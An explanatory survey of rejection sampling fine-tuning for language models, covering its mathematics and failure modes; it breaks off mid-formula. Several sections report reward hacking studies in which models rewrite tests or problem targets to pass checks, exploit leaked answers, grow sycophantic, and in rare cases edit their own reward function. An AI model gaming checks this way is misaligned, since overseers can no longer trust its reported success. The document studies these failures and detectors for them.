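# Failure modes of rejection sampling fine-tuning

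## How the method works and three explanations of its failures

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains a large language model on answers that the model itself has written. A developer gives the model a set of problems, samples several answers to each, discards the answers that fail a test and trains the model on the rest. The method needs no worked solutions from humans, and its training step is the one that developers already use on ordinary text. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, credit Yuan and colleagues with formally stating the method, which they applied to mathematical reasoning in 2023. The method has recurring failures, and researchers disagree about what causes them.

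### Sampling, filtering and training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling program draws one. Because of this draw, repeated attempts at the same problem yield different answers. The developer begins by collecting n answers per problem, and n varies widely. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round, while Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 answers to each of 100 problems in a single round.

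Next comes the filter. In mathematics it is usually a program that compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it is often a test suite. The answers that pass are the accepted samples, and the developer trains the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here D is the set of accepted samples, x is a problem, y is an answer, y_t is the t-th token of y, and π_θ is the model with parameters θ. Lowering L raises the probability of the tokens in the accepted samples. Rejected answers do not appear in the formula.

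The developer can stop there or run more rounds, which can take several forms. In RAFT, the online form that Xiong and colleagues study, each round samples from the current model and continues training it. STaR, an earlier related method, restarts training from the original model in every round. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained each round's model only on that round's data to make any collapse as visible as possible.

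Best-of-n selection replaces the yes/no test with a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to score answers. The developer keeps the highest-scoring of the n answers. Best-of-n therefore always keeps one answer, however poor, whereas a yes/no filter can reject all n. A larger n also pushes the selection further toward whatever the reward model scores highest, while a yes/no filter applies the same standard at any n. If F is the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by about nF^(n−1), assuming no ties. With n = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as common and a median answer half as common. Developers can also turn the score into a yes/no filter by accepting every answer above a threshold, and *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026)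 formalises this version.

The method is routine in 2026. Gurung and colleagues list the developers of the Qwen3, Kimi and GLM-5 models among its users. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard for training agents. On software repair tasks, for example, developers discard the runs whose patch fails the tests. Manning's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* ranks it among the most used and least documented methods of preference training, and notes that developers apply it at several points, even after reinforcement learning.

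Rejection sampling fine-tuning is often used as a warm-up before reinforcement learning, a practice Gurung and colleagues trace to DeepSeek among others. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO sample a group of answers to each problem, then make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all the answers fail or all succeed, there is no contrast to learn from and the problem yields no update. A warm-up therefore gives GRPO more usable problems when it lifts the model's success rate above zero, but fewer when it leaves the model writing the same answer every time.

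### The distribution that a yes/no filter aims at

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x before training, and let v(x,y) be 1 if the filter accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The accepted samples then follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)$$

where Z(x) is the acceptance rate, the chance that one sampled answer passes. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out what is special about q. Of all the distributions that contain only accepted answers, it lies closest to the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p. That divergence comes to −log Z(x), so the harder the problem, the further the model has to move.

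Training on accepted samples pulls the model toward q. Averaged over many samples, the next-token loss on a problem is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

H(q), the entropy of q (defined below), is fixed once the samples exist, so training can lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence between q and the trained model. This divergence is zero when the two are equal.

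Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.30 and by method B with probability 0.05. With probability 0.05 it reaches the right answer by luck through a wrong argument, C. Otherwise it fails. The filter compares final answers without error, so it accepts a sample with probability Z = 0.40.

| Way of answering | Before training | Accepted? | After ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
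| Method A | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.05 | yes | 0.125 |
| Lucky wrong argument C | 0.05 | yes | 0.125 |
| Failure | 0.60 | no | 0 |

Every accepted row's share of answers grows by the same factor, 1/0.40 = 2.5. The odds of A to B stay at six to one, so ideal training does not favour the more common method. The share of the lucky argument C grows as much as those of the sound ones, from one answer in twenty to one in eight.

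If the developer keeps every accepted sample, each problem's share of the training data is proportional to its acceptance rate, Z(x), so easy problems contribute more samples than hard ones. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, meaning the untrained model got at most one of eight attempts right. Those 34 supplied 595 of the 7,961 training samples, about 7%. Five problems had no accepted sample among 192 attempts and so contributed nothing.

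A developer can even out the weights by keeping a single sample per problem. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, kept the shortest accepted answer out of eight. But that rule changes the target, because it favours whichever method takes fewer words. A problem without an accepted sample also still adds nothing to the training data.

### Measuring success and variety

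The standard measure of what a model can solve in several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one problem with success rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In the example, where p starts at 0.40, pass@1 is 0.40 and pass@4 is 0.87. Benchmarks report the average over many problems, and the choice of k can reverse how two models rank on that average. A model that succeeds half the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 0.50 and a pass@8 above 0.99. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 0.60 on both. Researchers therefore look at large k to see whether a model has become reliable on some problems by losing the ability to solve others.

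Rath and colleagues stress that pass@k does not measure how the correct answers differ from one another, since the formula contains only p. If training had removed method B and left A at 0.875 and C at 0.125, pass@k would still equal 1 for every k, as it does for the model in the table.

Entropy fills part of this gap. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

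Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. Researchers compute it over next tokens or over final answers, and Rath and colleagues report the two separately.

Entropy can fall without damage to the model, because removing failures lowers it. In the example, counting failure as one outcome, entropy falls from 1.40 bits to 1.06 even though A and B keep the same odds relative to each other. Losing B as well would lower it to 0.54 bits. Experiments that report falling entropy therefore have to show whether the fall came from removing failures or from losing successful outcomes such as B.

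### Five failures

In reward hacking, answers that exploit a flaw in the scoring pass the filter and become more common through training. False positives, such as argument C, are right answers with wrong reasoning, and the model learns the reasoning along with the answer. Unsolved problems add nothing to the training data, so the method improves the model least where it is weakest. The model's answers can become less diverse as it stops using correct approaches it once used. Finally, accuracy can rise for a few rounds and then fall. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports this on medical questions for STaR and another iterated variant, ReST-EM.

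### The filter as the cause

A model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to degrade, which researchers call model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents filtering as the remedy because the filter, a human or a better model, brings in information from outside the loop. In this account, each acceptance or rejection adds one bit of outside evidence about the truth.

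The analysis uses linear regression, where a learner estimates an unknown vector of coefficients, θ*. The filter has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to θ_c's prediction. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the filter's bias. Filtering reduces the random error in the learner's estimate but also draws that estimate toward θ_c. Early on, when the learner's estimate is noisy, the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, the learner converges to θ_c and takes on the filter's bias, so the early gains level off and can reverse. A stricter filter with the same bias changes how fast the learner converges but not the estimate it reaches.

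If the argument also holds for language models, failures should result from the filter's errors. A better filter should then reduce failures, a higher threshold on the same faulty score should not help for long, and repeated rounds with an unbiased filter should not end in decline. This account fits reward hacking and false positives well, but not unsolved problems, because even a perfect checker would reject every failed answer.

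### Training on successes alone as the cause

Xiong and colleagues studied RAFT on mathematical problems, where a program can check the final answer. They argue that training only on accepted samples makes the model improve quickly at first but also makes its entropy drop quickly. A model with low entropy rarely produces a new line of reasoning, so later rounds find little that earlier rounds had not, and progress slows.

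GRPO uses the failures as well. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is right, that answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, whereas RAFT gives the right answer a weight of 1 and ignores the others. The negative weights matter because probabilities must sum to one. Lowering the probability of a frequent wrong answer frees probability for the alternatives, including correct answers that were not sampled. Raising the probability of an accepted answer takes probability from those alternatives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *RIFT*, that discarding failed answers wastes the compute used to generate them.

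If this explanation is right, even a perfect filter would not prevent the loss of diversity. Adding failed samples to the training signal should prevent much of that loss, without any change to the problems or the filter. The explanation is weaker for unsolved problems, because GRPO gives every answer in a group of four a weight of zero when all four are wrong.

It is also hard to reconcile with the mathematics above, where ideal training on successes alone keeps the ratio of A to B at six to one. Kruszewski and colleagues draw nearly the opposite contrast. Rejection sampling fine-tuning minimises KL(q‖π_θ), which becomes large when the model gives very little probability to any part of q. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which can stay small in that case, and they blame this for its loss of diversity. However, their equivalence between rejection sampling fine-tuning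 and minimising KL(q‖π_θ) assumes a fixed set of samples from the original model, while RAFT keeps sampling from a model that has already changed.

### The settings of the process as the cause

If the ideal version of the method preserves the odds between correct approaches, the damage may come from real runs departing from it. Sampling temperature is an easy example to calculate. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before the draw, so values below 1 favour tokens that are already likely. Suppose the first token settles whether the model uses A or B. At T = 0.5, the odds of six to one become 36 to one in the accepted samples. If the model fits those samples and the developer repeats the round, the odds become 1,296 to one, even though the filter has made no errors.

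The chance that method B never appears also depends on the number of samples, falling from 81% with four attempts at the problem to 4% with 64. Gurung and colleagues observe that independent samples are often surface variations on one strategy, so extra samples may help less than this in practice.

Each further pass over the data also brings the model closer to reproducing only the accepted samples, because the loss on a finite set is lowest when it does exactly that. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links longer supervised fine-tuning to lower entropy at the start of reinforcement learning. During GRPO, the entropy ratio between a model fine-tuned for 1.0 pass and one fine-tuned for 5.8 passes grew from 4.3 to 12.3. The same could happen when rejection sampling fine-tuning is used as a warm-up for reinforcement learning.

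*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies self-training in general, but it has the kind of design needed to test this explanation. In its standard loop, the current model answers a pool of questions and then trains for two passes on 3,000 of its own question–answer pairs. Each variant changes one element: a single pass, half as many answers for the same number of training steps, several samples per question, or sampling without the usual cut-off for unlikely tokens.

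If the settings explanation is right, these changes will make the loss of diversity and the later decline appear or disappear, even with the same filter and training only on successes. If diversity instead collapses under every reasonable choice of settings and recovers only when the loss includes failed samples, Xiong and colleagues' explanation is better.

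## Reward hacking passed on by the filter

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers exploit a flaw in the reward model, and that these answers always get the highest score. Best-of-n then selects an exploit whenever at least one of the n samples contains it, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

This comes to about 15% for 16 samples and 47% for 64. Best-of-n keeps one answer per problem, so the exploit makes up the same share of the training data. A model that fits this data well will use the exploit in that share of its answers, even when the developer samples only one answer per problem. A second round of best-of-16, starting from 15%, would raise the share to 92%.

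A yes/no filter amplifies exploits less on easy problems than on hard ones. If it accepts 40% of samples, an exploit that passes the filter grows from 1% of all samples to 2.5% of accepted ones. On a hard problem where 1% of samples are legitimate solutions and 1% are exploits that pass, half the accepted samples are exploits. If the model never solves the problem legitimately, all the accepted samples are exploits.

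Africa and Mani (2026) prove in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that picking the highest-scoring of k samples makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. A larger k strengthens this effect. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to have the fault, selection makes it rarer. A single exploitable error in a reward model can therefore do more harm than many errors that do not favour the fault.

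The exploit also has to appear among the samples. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) makes this more likely by having the model reflect on its earlier attempts before trying again. Training GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring answers found this way may have made it more prone to exploits than training it on those from ordinary sampling. In very rare cases, the model edited its own reward function.

### Strong selection with an imperfect reward model

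To measure the damage, researchers need to know the true quality of the selected answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained other reward models, nearly all much smaller, on its preferences and used these proxies to pick the best of n answers. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the formula

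$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here R is the gain in gold score, KL measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. KL grows with the logarithm of n, so moving from the peak to zero takes many more samples: KL is about 1.8 at n = 16, 3.2 at n = 64 and 10 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

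Simple random error cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some answers would be selected for their noise, but the gold score would still rise. The fall requires either noise that breaks these assumptions or errors that selection can exploit. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments did not train a model on the selected answers, but a model that reproduced those answers faithfully would also match their quality.

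Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found the same pattern in *From Curiosity to Caution*, where they used a reward model to select among answers sampled from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

The proposed remedy is to lower the scores of atypical answers, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. This mostly prevented the fall in accuracy on GSM8K, where accuracy was still 81.1% at 512 samples. On the harder tasks, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Picking the most typical answer without the reward model's score worked better on those tasks, with 22.1% accuracy.

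How far a developer can push selection depends on the preference data behind the reward model. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more selection adds risk without adding gain. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the formula lets n grow roughly in proportion to the data. The returns are modest, however. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

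Developers can also retrain the reward model between rounds on answers from the latest model, so that exploits that have become common no longer score highly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small models, using PPO, a reinforcement learning method, instead of rejection sampling. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed but did not close. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best.

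Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model, as STaR does, was the most robust choice. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, as in RAFT, the model did not recover from early exploitation, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Retraining the reward model made it a better filter but did not undo what the fine-tuned model had already learned. These results are evidence for both the settings explanation and the filter explanation.

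### Cheating that passes the tests

When the filter is a test suite, a model may be able to cheat by changing the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies this with a small task in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7. The model can edit both the Python file that states the problem and the one that tests the solution. Instead of solving the problem, it can change the target to suit an easier expression or rewrite the test so that everything passes.

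The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An answer counts as cheating when it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

The training data came from a stronger teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, rather than from the models being trained. This makes the experiment distillation, not rejection sampling fine-tuning in the strict sense, but the filter works the same way. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of o4-mini's solutions, or traces, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated. It sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and in such cases a yes/no filter has few honest answers to accept.

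After fine-tuning on these traces, the student models almost never cheated, as expected given that only 1.2% of the traces contained cheating. A developer who tested them at this stage would have seen almost nothing wrong. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO on the proxy reward, and cheating rose sharply within 100 steps in the susceptible ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the cheating rate peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

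The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share a monitoring model judged to be exploits rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it.

The cheating rate stayed near zero throughout for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The amount of cheating data seems to have mattered for Llama-3.2-3B. With datasets of 2,000 traces, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating, its cheating rate during reinforcement learning rose to about 80% in every case, and it rose faster when more of the traces contained cheating.

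Khalifa and colleagues also removed every cheating trace before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. Only the filtering of the fine-tuning data changed, so this is strong evidence that the filter passed on the cheating. The method is less useful in practice because it requires the true reward, which developers seldom have on real tasks.

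### Filtering a model's own exploits

A model that generates its own training data can only pass on exploits it already produces. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested rejection sampling fine-tuning on a model that had begun to reward hack. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on problems whose prompts leaked the answer. In mathematics, for example, the answer was disguised as a problem ID. They stopped training before the exploit became dominant, sampled answers from the model and kept the correct ones.

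They then chose a subset of these answers for fine-tuning, either at random or with one of two detectors. TRACE, an earlier detector, cuts the reasoning short and checks how soon the model can give the right answer. GRIFT, their own detector, computes how training on each answer would change the model's parameters and sorts the answers into two clusters by the direction of that change. A strong language model then inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the exploits.

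True accuracy in the table counts only answers that stay correct when the leaked hint is wrong.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random subset | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's subset | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's subset | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without leaks | 48.4% | 36.5% |

On code, both weaker filters left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, while GRIFT improved it. The pipeline was otherwise the same, so the choice of samples determined whether fine-tuning helped or harmed the model. Even the random subset helped a little on mathematics and on multiple-choice logic questions, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 48.3%. Accepted samples can evidently teach enough real skill to outweigh the exploits among them. GRIFT's subset was still imperfect. In mathematics, 88% of it passed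 the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% of TRACE's.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

These results leave open whether a filter that caught every exploit would be enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to produce reward hacking with training data that contained no hacks. GPT-4o-mini received programming problems that each included one wrong test case. It could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. With a system prompt that encouraged this, it hacked 28% of the time.

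The experimenters sampled ten answers per problem, selected for honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. A language model judged the answers, and a manual check caught two or three hacks that it had missed, leaving 146 samples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training. The increase was nearly as large as from ordinary training on data consisting entirely of hacks, although that comparison is loose because the ordinary training kept the encouraging prompt.

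Commenters objected that the reasoning in the kept answers was suspicious, because in some samples the model considered special-casing a test before writing an honest solution. The experimenters then analysed the reasoning and found that 50% of it mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noted that a test was wrong. They judged two of ten random samples suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The labels were therefore perfect only for the final code, but the model also trained on the reasoning. Several commenters asked for a run trained on the code alone to show how much the reasoning contributed, but the post does not include one.

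Another commenter noted that training and evaluation differed because the experimenters removed hacks only from the training data. That difference cannot fully explain the increase in hacking, because the control run had it too. When the experimenters kept the encouraging prompt during training, the same filtering reduced hacking. The increase therefore depended on changing the prompt between sampling and training, which ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning does not do.

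The effect also depended on how often the model hacked before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less than before after training on the honest answers without the prompt, but still more than after training with it. A filter that checks only the outcome can therefore be enough under ordinary conditions and fail when the developer changes the prompt. The experimenters thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models hack.

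### Selection that reduced reward hacking

Africa and Mani found weak evidence of the opposite effect. They first fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to reward hack, such as by hard-coding the answers to tests or choosing a lenient grader. They then trained each model on its own answers, using an independent reward model to pick the best of several per prompt. With five repetitions per model, reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, by 6.2 percentage points on average. This is not statistically significant (p = 0.263). If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

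It is doubtful that the selection caused even this reduction. When Africa and Mani trained the same four models on one answer per prompt, with no selection, hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs, by 7.1 points on average. The test also differs from the 1% example because the models had learned their exploits from separate training data, not by finding flaws in this reward model, so there was no particular reason for the exploits to get the highest scores.

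The same procedure also increased sycophancy in models fine-tuned to be sycophantic, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs (p = 0.0004), though by only 1.5 points on average. Without selection, it fell slightly on average.

Model size may matter too. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs on two 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average, when the training answers were generated in other ways, such as keeping the answer the model itself gives the highest probability. Africa and Mani did not repeat the reward-model test at that size.

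## Flawed reasoning that is kept and problems that are never solved

Cheating on tests requires a flaw in the tests, but a lucky wrong argument can pass even a faultless answer checker. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a problem with probability s and then always gets the right answer. Otherwise its reasoning is unsound, but it still hits the right answer with probability g. The flawed share of the accepted samples is then

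$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

If a model reaches the correct answer through sound reasoning with probability s, and flawed reasoning reaches it by luck with probability g, the flawed share of the kept solutions is larger on harder problems, where s is lower. With five answer options, a random guess gives g = 0.2, and the flawed share is 12% when s = 0.6 and 79% when s = 0.05. Open numerical answers are harder to guess. With g = 0.01, the flawed share is 16% at s = 0.05, but it still reaches 91% at s = 0.001.

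Drawing more samples does not change these shares, but it adds problems to the training set that the model cannot solve with sound reasoning. If s = 0 and g = 0.01, a batch of 64 samples contains at least one right answer 47% of the time, and every such answer comes from flawed reasoning.

### How common false positives are

In an early check described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) examined by hand the reasoning of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical and scientific text. They used problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. Among answers with the right final result, fewer than 5% had faulty or incomplete reasoning at the easiest level, compared with 30% at the hardest. The average was 8%. These rates are rough because the check covered only 20 problems per level.

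One study estimated that when a model got a problem right only once in 256 attempts, that single right answer was a false positive 30% of the time. A developer who samples a hard problem hundreds of times adds answers like these to the training data.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions from newer models step by step. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the false-positive rate again rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. Specialised training mattered more than size. On AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Picking the best of many answers with a reward model did not close the gap between automatic and human-checked accuracy, even as the number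 of samples grew.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Four annotators then sorted the model's false positives into six types of reasoning failure.

| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
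| Numerical coincidence | It cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | It tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The right result appears without a derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the assumption happens to fit | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

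Some of these false positives are gaps in rigour that a teacher might forgive, but miracle steps are more serious. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling answers from its pretraining data. They made it answer without reasoning and collected 64 of its most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other false positives.

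This evidence for memorisation is only correlational, but it suggests that g can be far higher than the success rate of blind guessing, which is 1 in 1,000 on AIME. If a model recalls the answer half the time, g = 0.5, and at s = 0.05 about 90% of the accepted samples are flawed.

Leading models of 2025 also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen this way, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions.

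Mang and colleagues then kept the reinforcement learning the same but replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole solution from 0 to 10, using a rubric (a list of criteria) that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

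On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged soundness, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. The increase came from changing only the reward, which supports the filter explanation, although the experiment used reinforcement learning. The rubric scores are also an imperfect filter, since 17.6% of the solutions with the top score in a separate test were false positives.

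### The dispute over training on wrong answers

It is less clear how much false positives harm a model that trains on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *STaR* that sampling at higher temperatures produced more right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and consistently worse models. In arithmetic, the model's written steps gradually became meaningless and its progress stalled. They attributed this to the bad reasoning, but a higher temperature also changes the samples in other ways. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that false positives teach a model answers instead of methods, but they did not train a model to test this.

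Two recent studies seem to suggest the opposite. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B. They trained some models on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers, and 94.7% of their gain over the untrained models.

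The models improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 percentage points on these, compared with 23.3 from training on right answers. If it had mainly memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training mostly teaches a way of working through problems, such as breaking them into steps, and that an error in one step does little to stop the model from learning it.

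Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found much the same with solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT. The smaller Gemma-2-2B solved 40% of GSM8K's school math problems after training on solutions with wrong answers, compared with 38% after training on those with right answers and 29% after training on human solutions. The number puzzle Countdown was an exception, with the same model solving 16% after training on wrong answers and 36% after training on right ones. In Countdown the answer is the calculation itself, so a wrong answer is a bad example of what the model has to learn.

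However, a solution with a wrong answer may be sound except for one slip, whereas a false positive, which reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, may have no sound argument at all. In one problem from Chandra and colleagues, a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Gemma-2-27B-IT counted some cases twice and left others out, but still arrived at the right total of nine. In a small check by hand, Chandra and colleagues judged 4 of 10 of its right-answer solutions fundamentally flawed and found only minor problems in 6 of 10 wrong-answer solutions. Comparing solutions with right and wrong answers is therefore a poor way to compare sound and unsound reasoning.

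Both studies also measured success by final answers or passed tests, so a model that had learned to jump to remembered answers would score no worse. Mang and colleagues' count of sound solutions would detect this problem, but neither study used such a measure to compare its trained models.

In another, more direct test of flawed reasoning, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH was 23% without the flawed solutions, 18% when they made up a quarter of the training data, 14% at half and 8% when they were all of it. Training on pervasively bad reasoning therefore lowers accuracy, though isolated slips probably matter little.

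However, even these flawed solutions ended in wrong answers. A direct test would train one model on sound solutions and another on false positives for the same problems, then check both models' reasoning.

### Problems without an accepted sample

Drawing more samples can sometimes yield a solution to an unsolved problem, but better filtering cannot. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, 64 samples contain no success 94% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 samples.

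Developers can counter the tilt toward easy problems by distributing their samples better. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of RAFT that estimates each problem's acceptance rate and the problem's effect on the model's parameters, then sets the number of samples accordingly. This version converged two to four times as fast as ordinary RAFT, but no allocation of samples helps with problems where the success rate is zero.

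In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues found that a model trained with their STaR loop eventually stopped solving new problems. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it, a step they call rationalization. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

The benefit of rationalization varied by task. In arithmetic, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with rationalization. Without it, the model generally had to master each length of number before it made progress on the next. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answer options, final accuracy was 72.5% with rationalization and 68.8% without. On GSM8K, it was 10.7% with rationalization and 10.1% without, and rationalization supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems. These low scores reflect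 the use of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021.

Showing the model the answer pushes g toward 1. At g = 1, the formula gives a flawed share of 1 − s, which is 95% at s = 0.05, so the remedy works only if seeing the answer also makes sound reasoning much more likely. Yao and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, models often wrote wrong reasoning and then gave the correct answer anyway. Arithmetic is safer because faulty working usually led to a wrong sum, even when the model had seen the right one. This may partly explain why rationalization helped so much in arithmetic.

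A hint can also leave out the answer. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model to write hints whenever all of the first model's attempts at a problem fail. The second model receives a failed attempt and a reference solution, and is penalized if its hint gives away the answer or a key calculation. The first model then tries again with the hint.

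A success with a hint is useful only if it carries over to the original problem. Xia and colleagues therefore measure hint reliance, ρ, which is how much more probable the successful solutions are with the hint than without it, averaged on a logarithmic scale. They prove that

$$p \ \ge\ p_h\, e^{-\rho}$$

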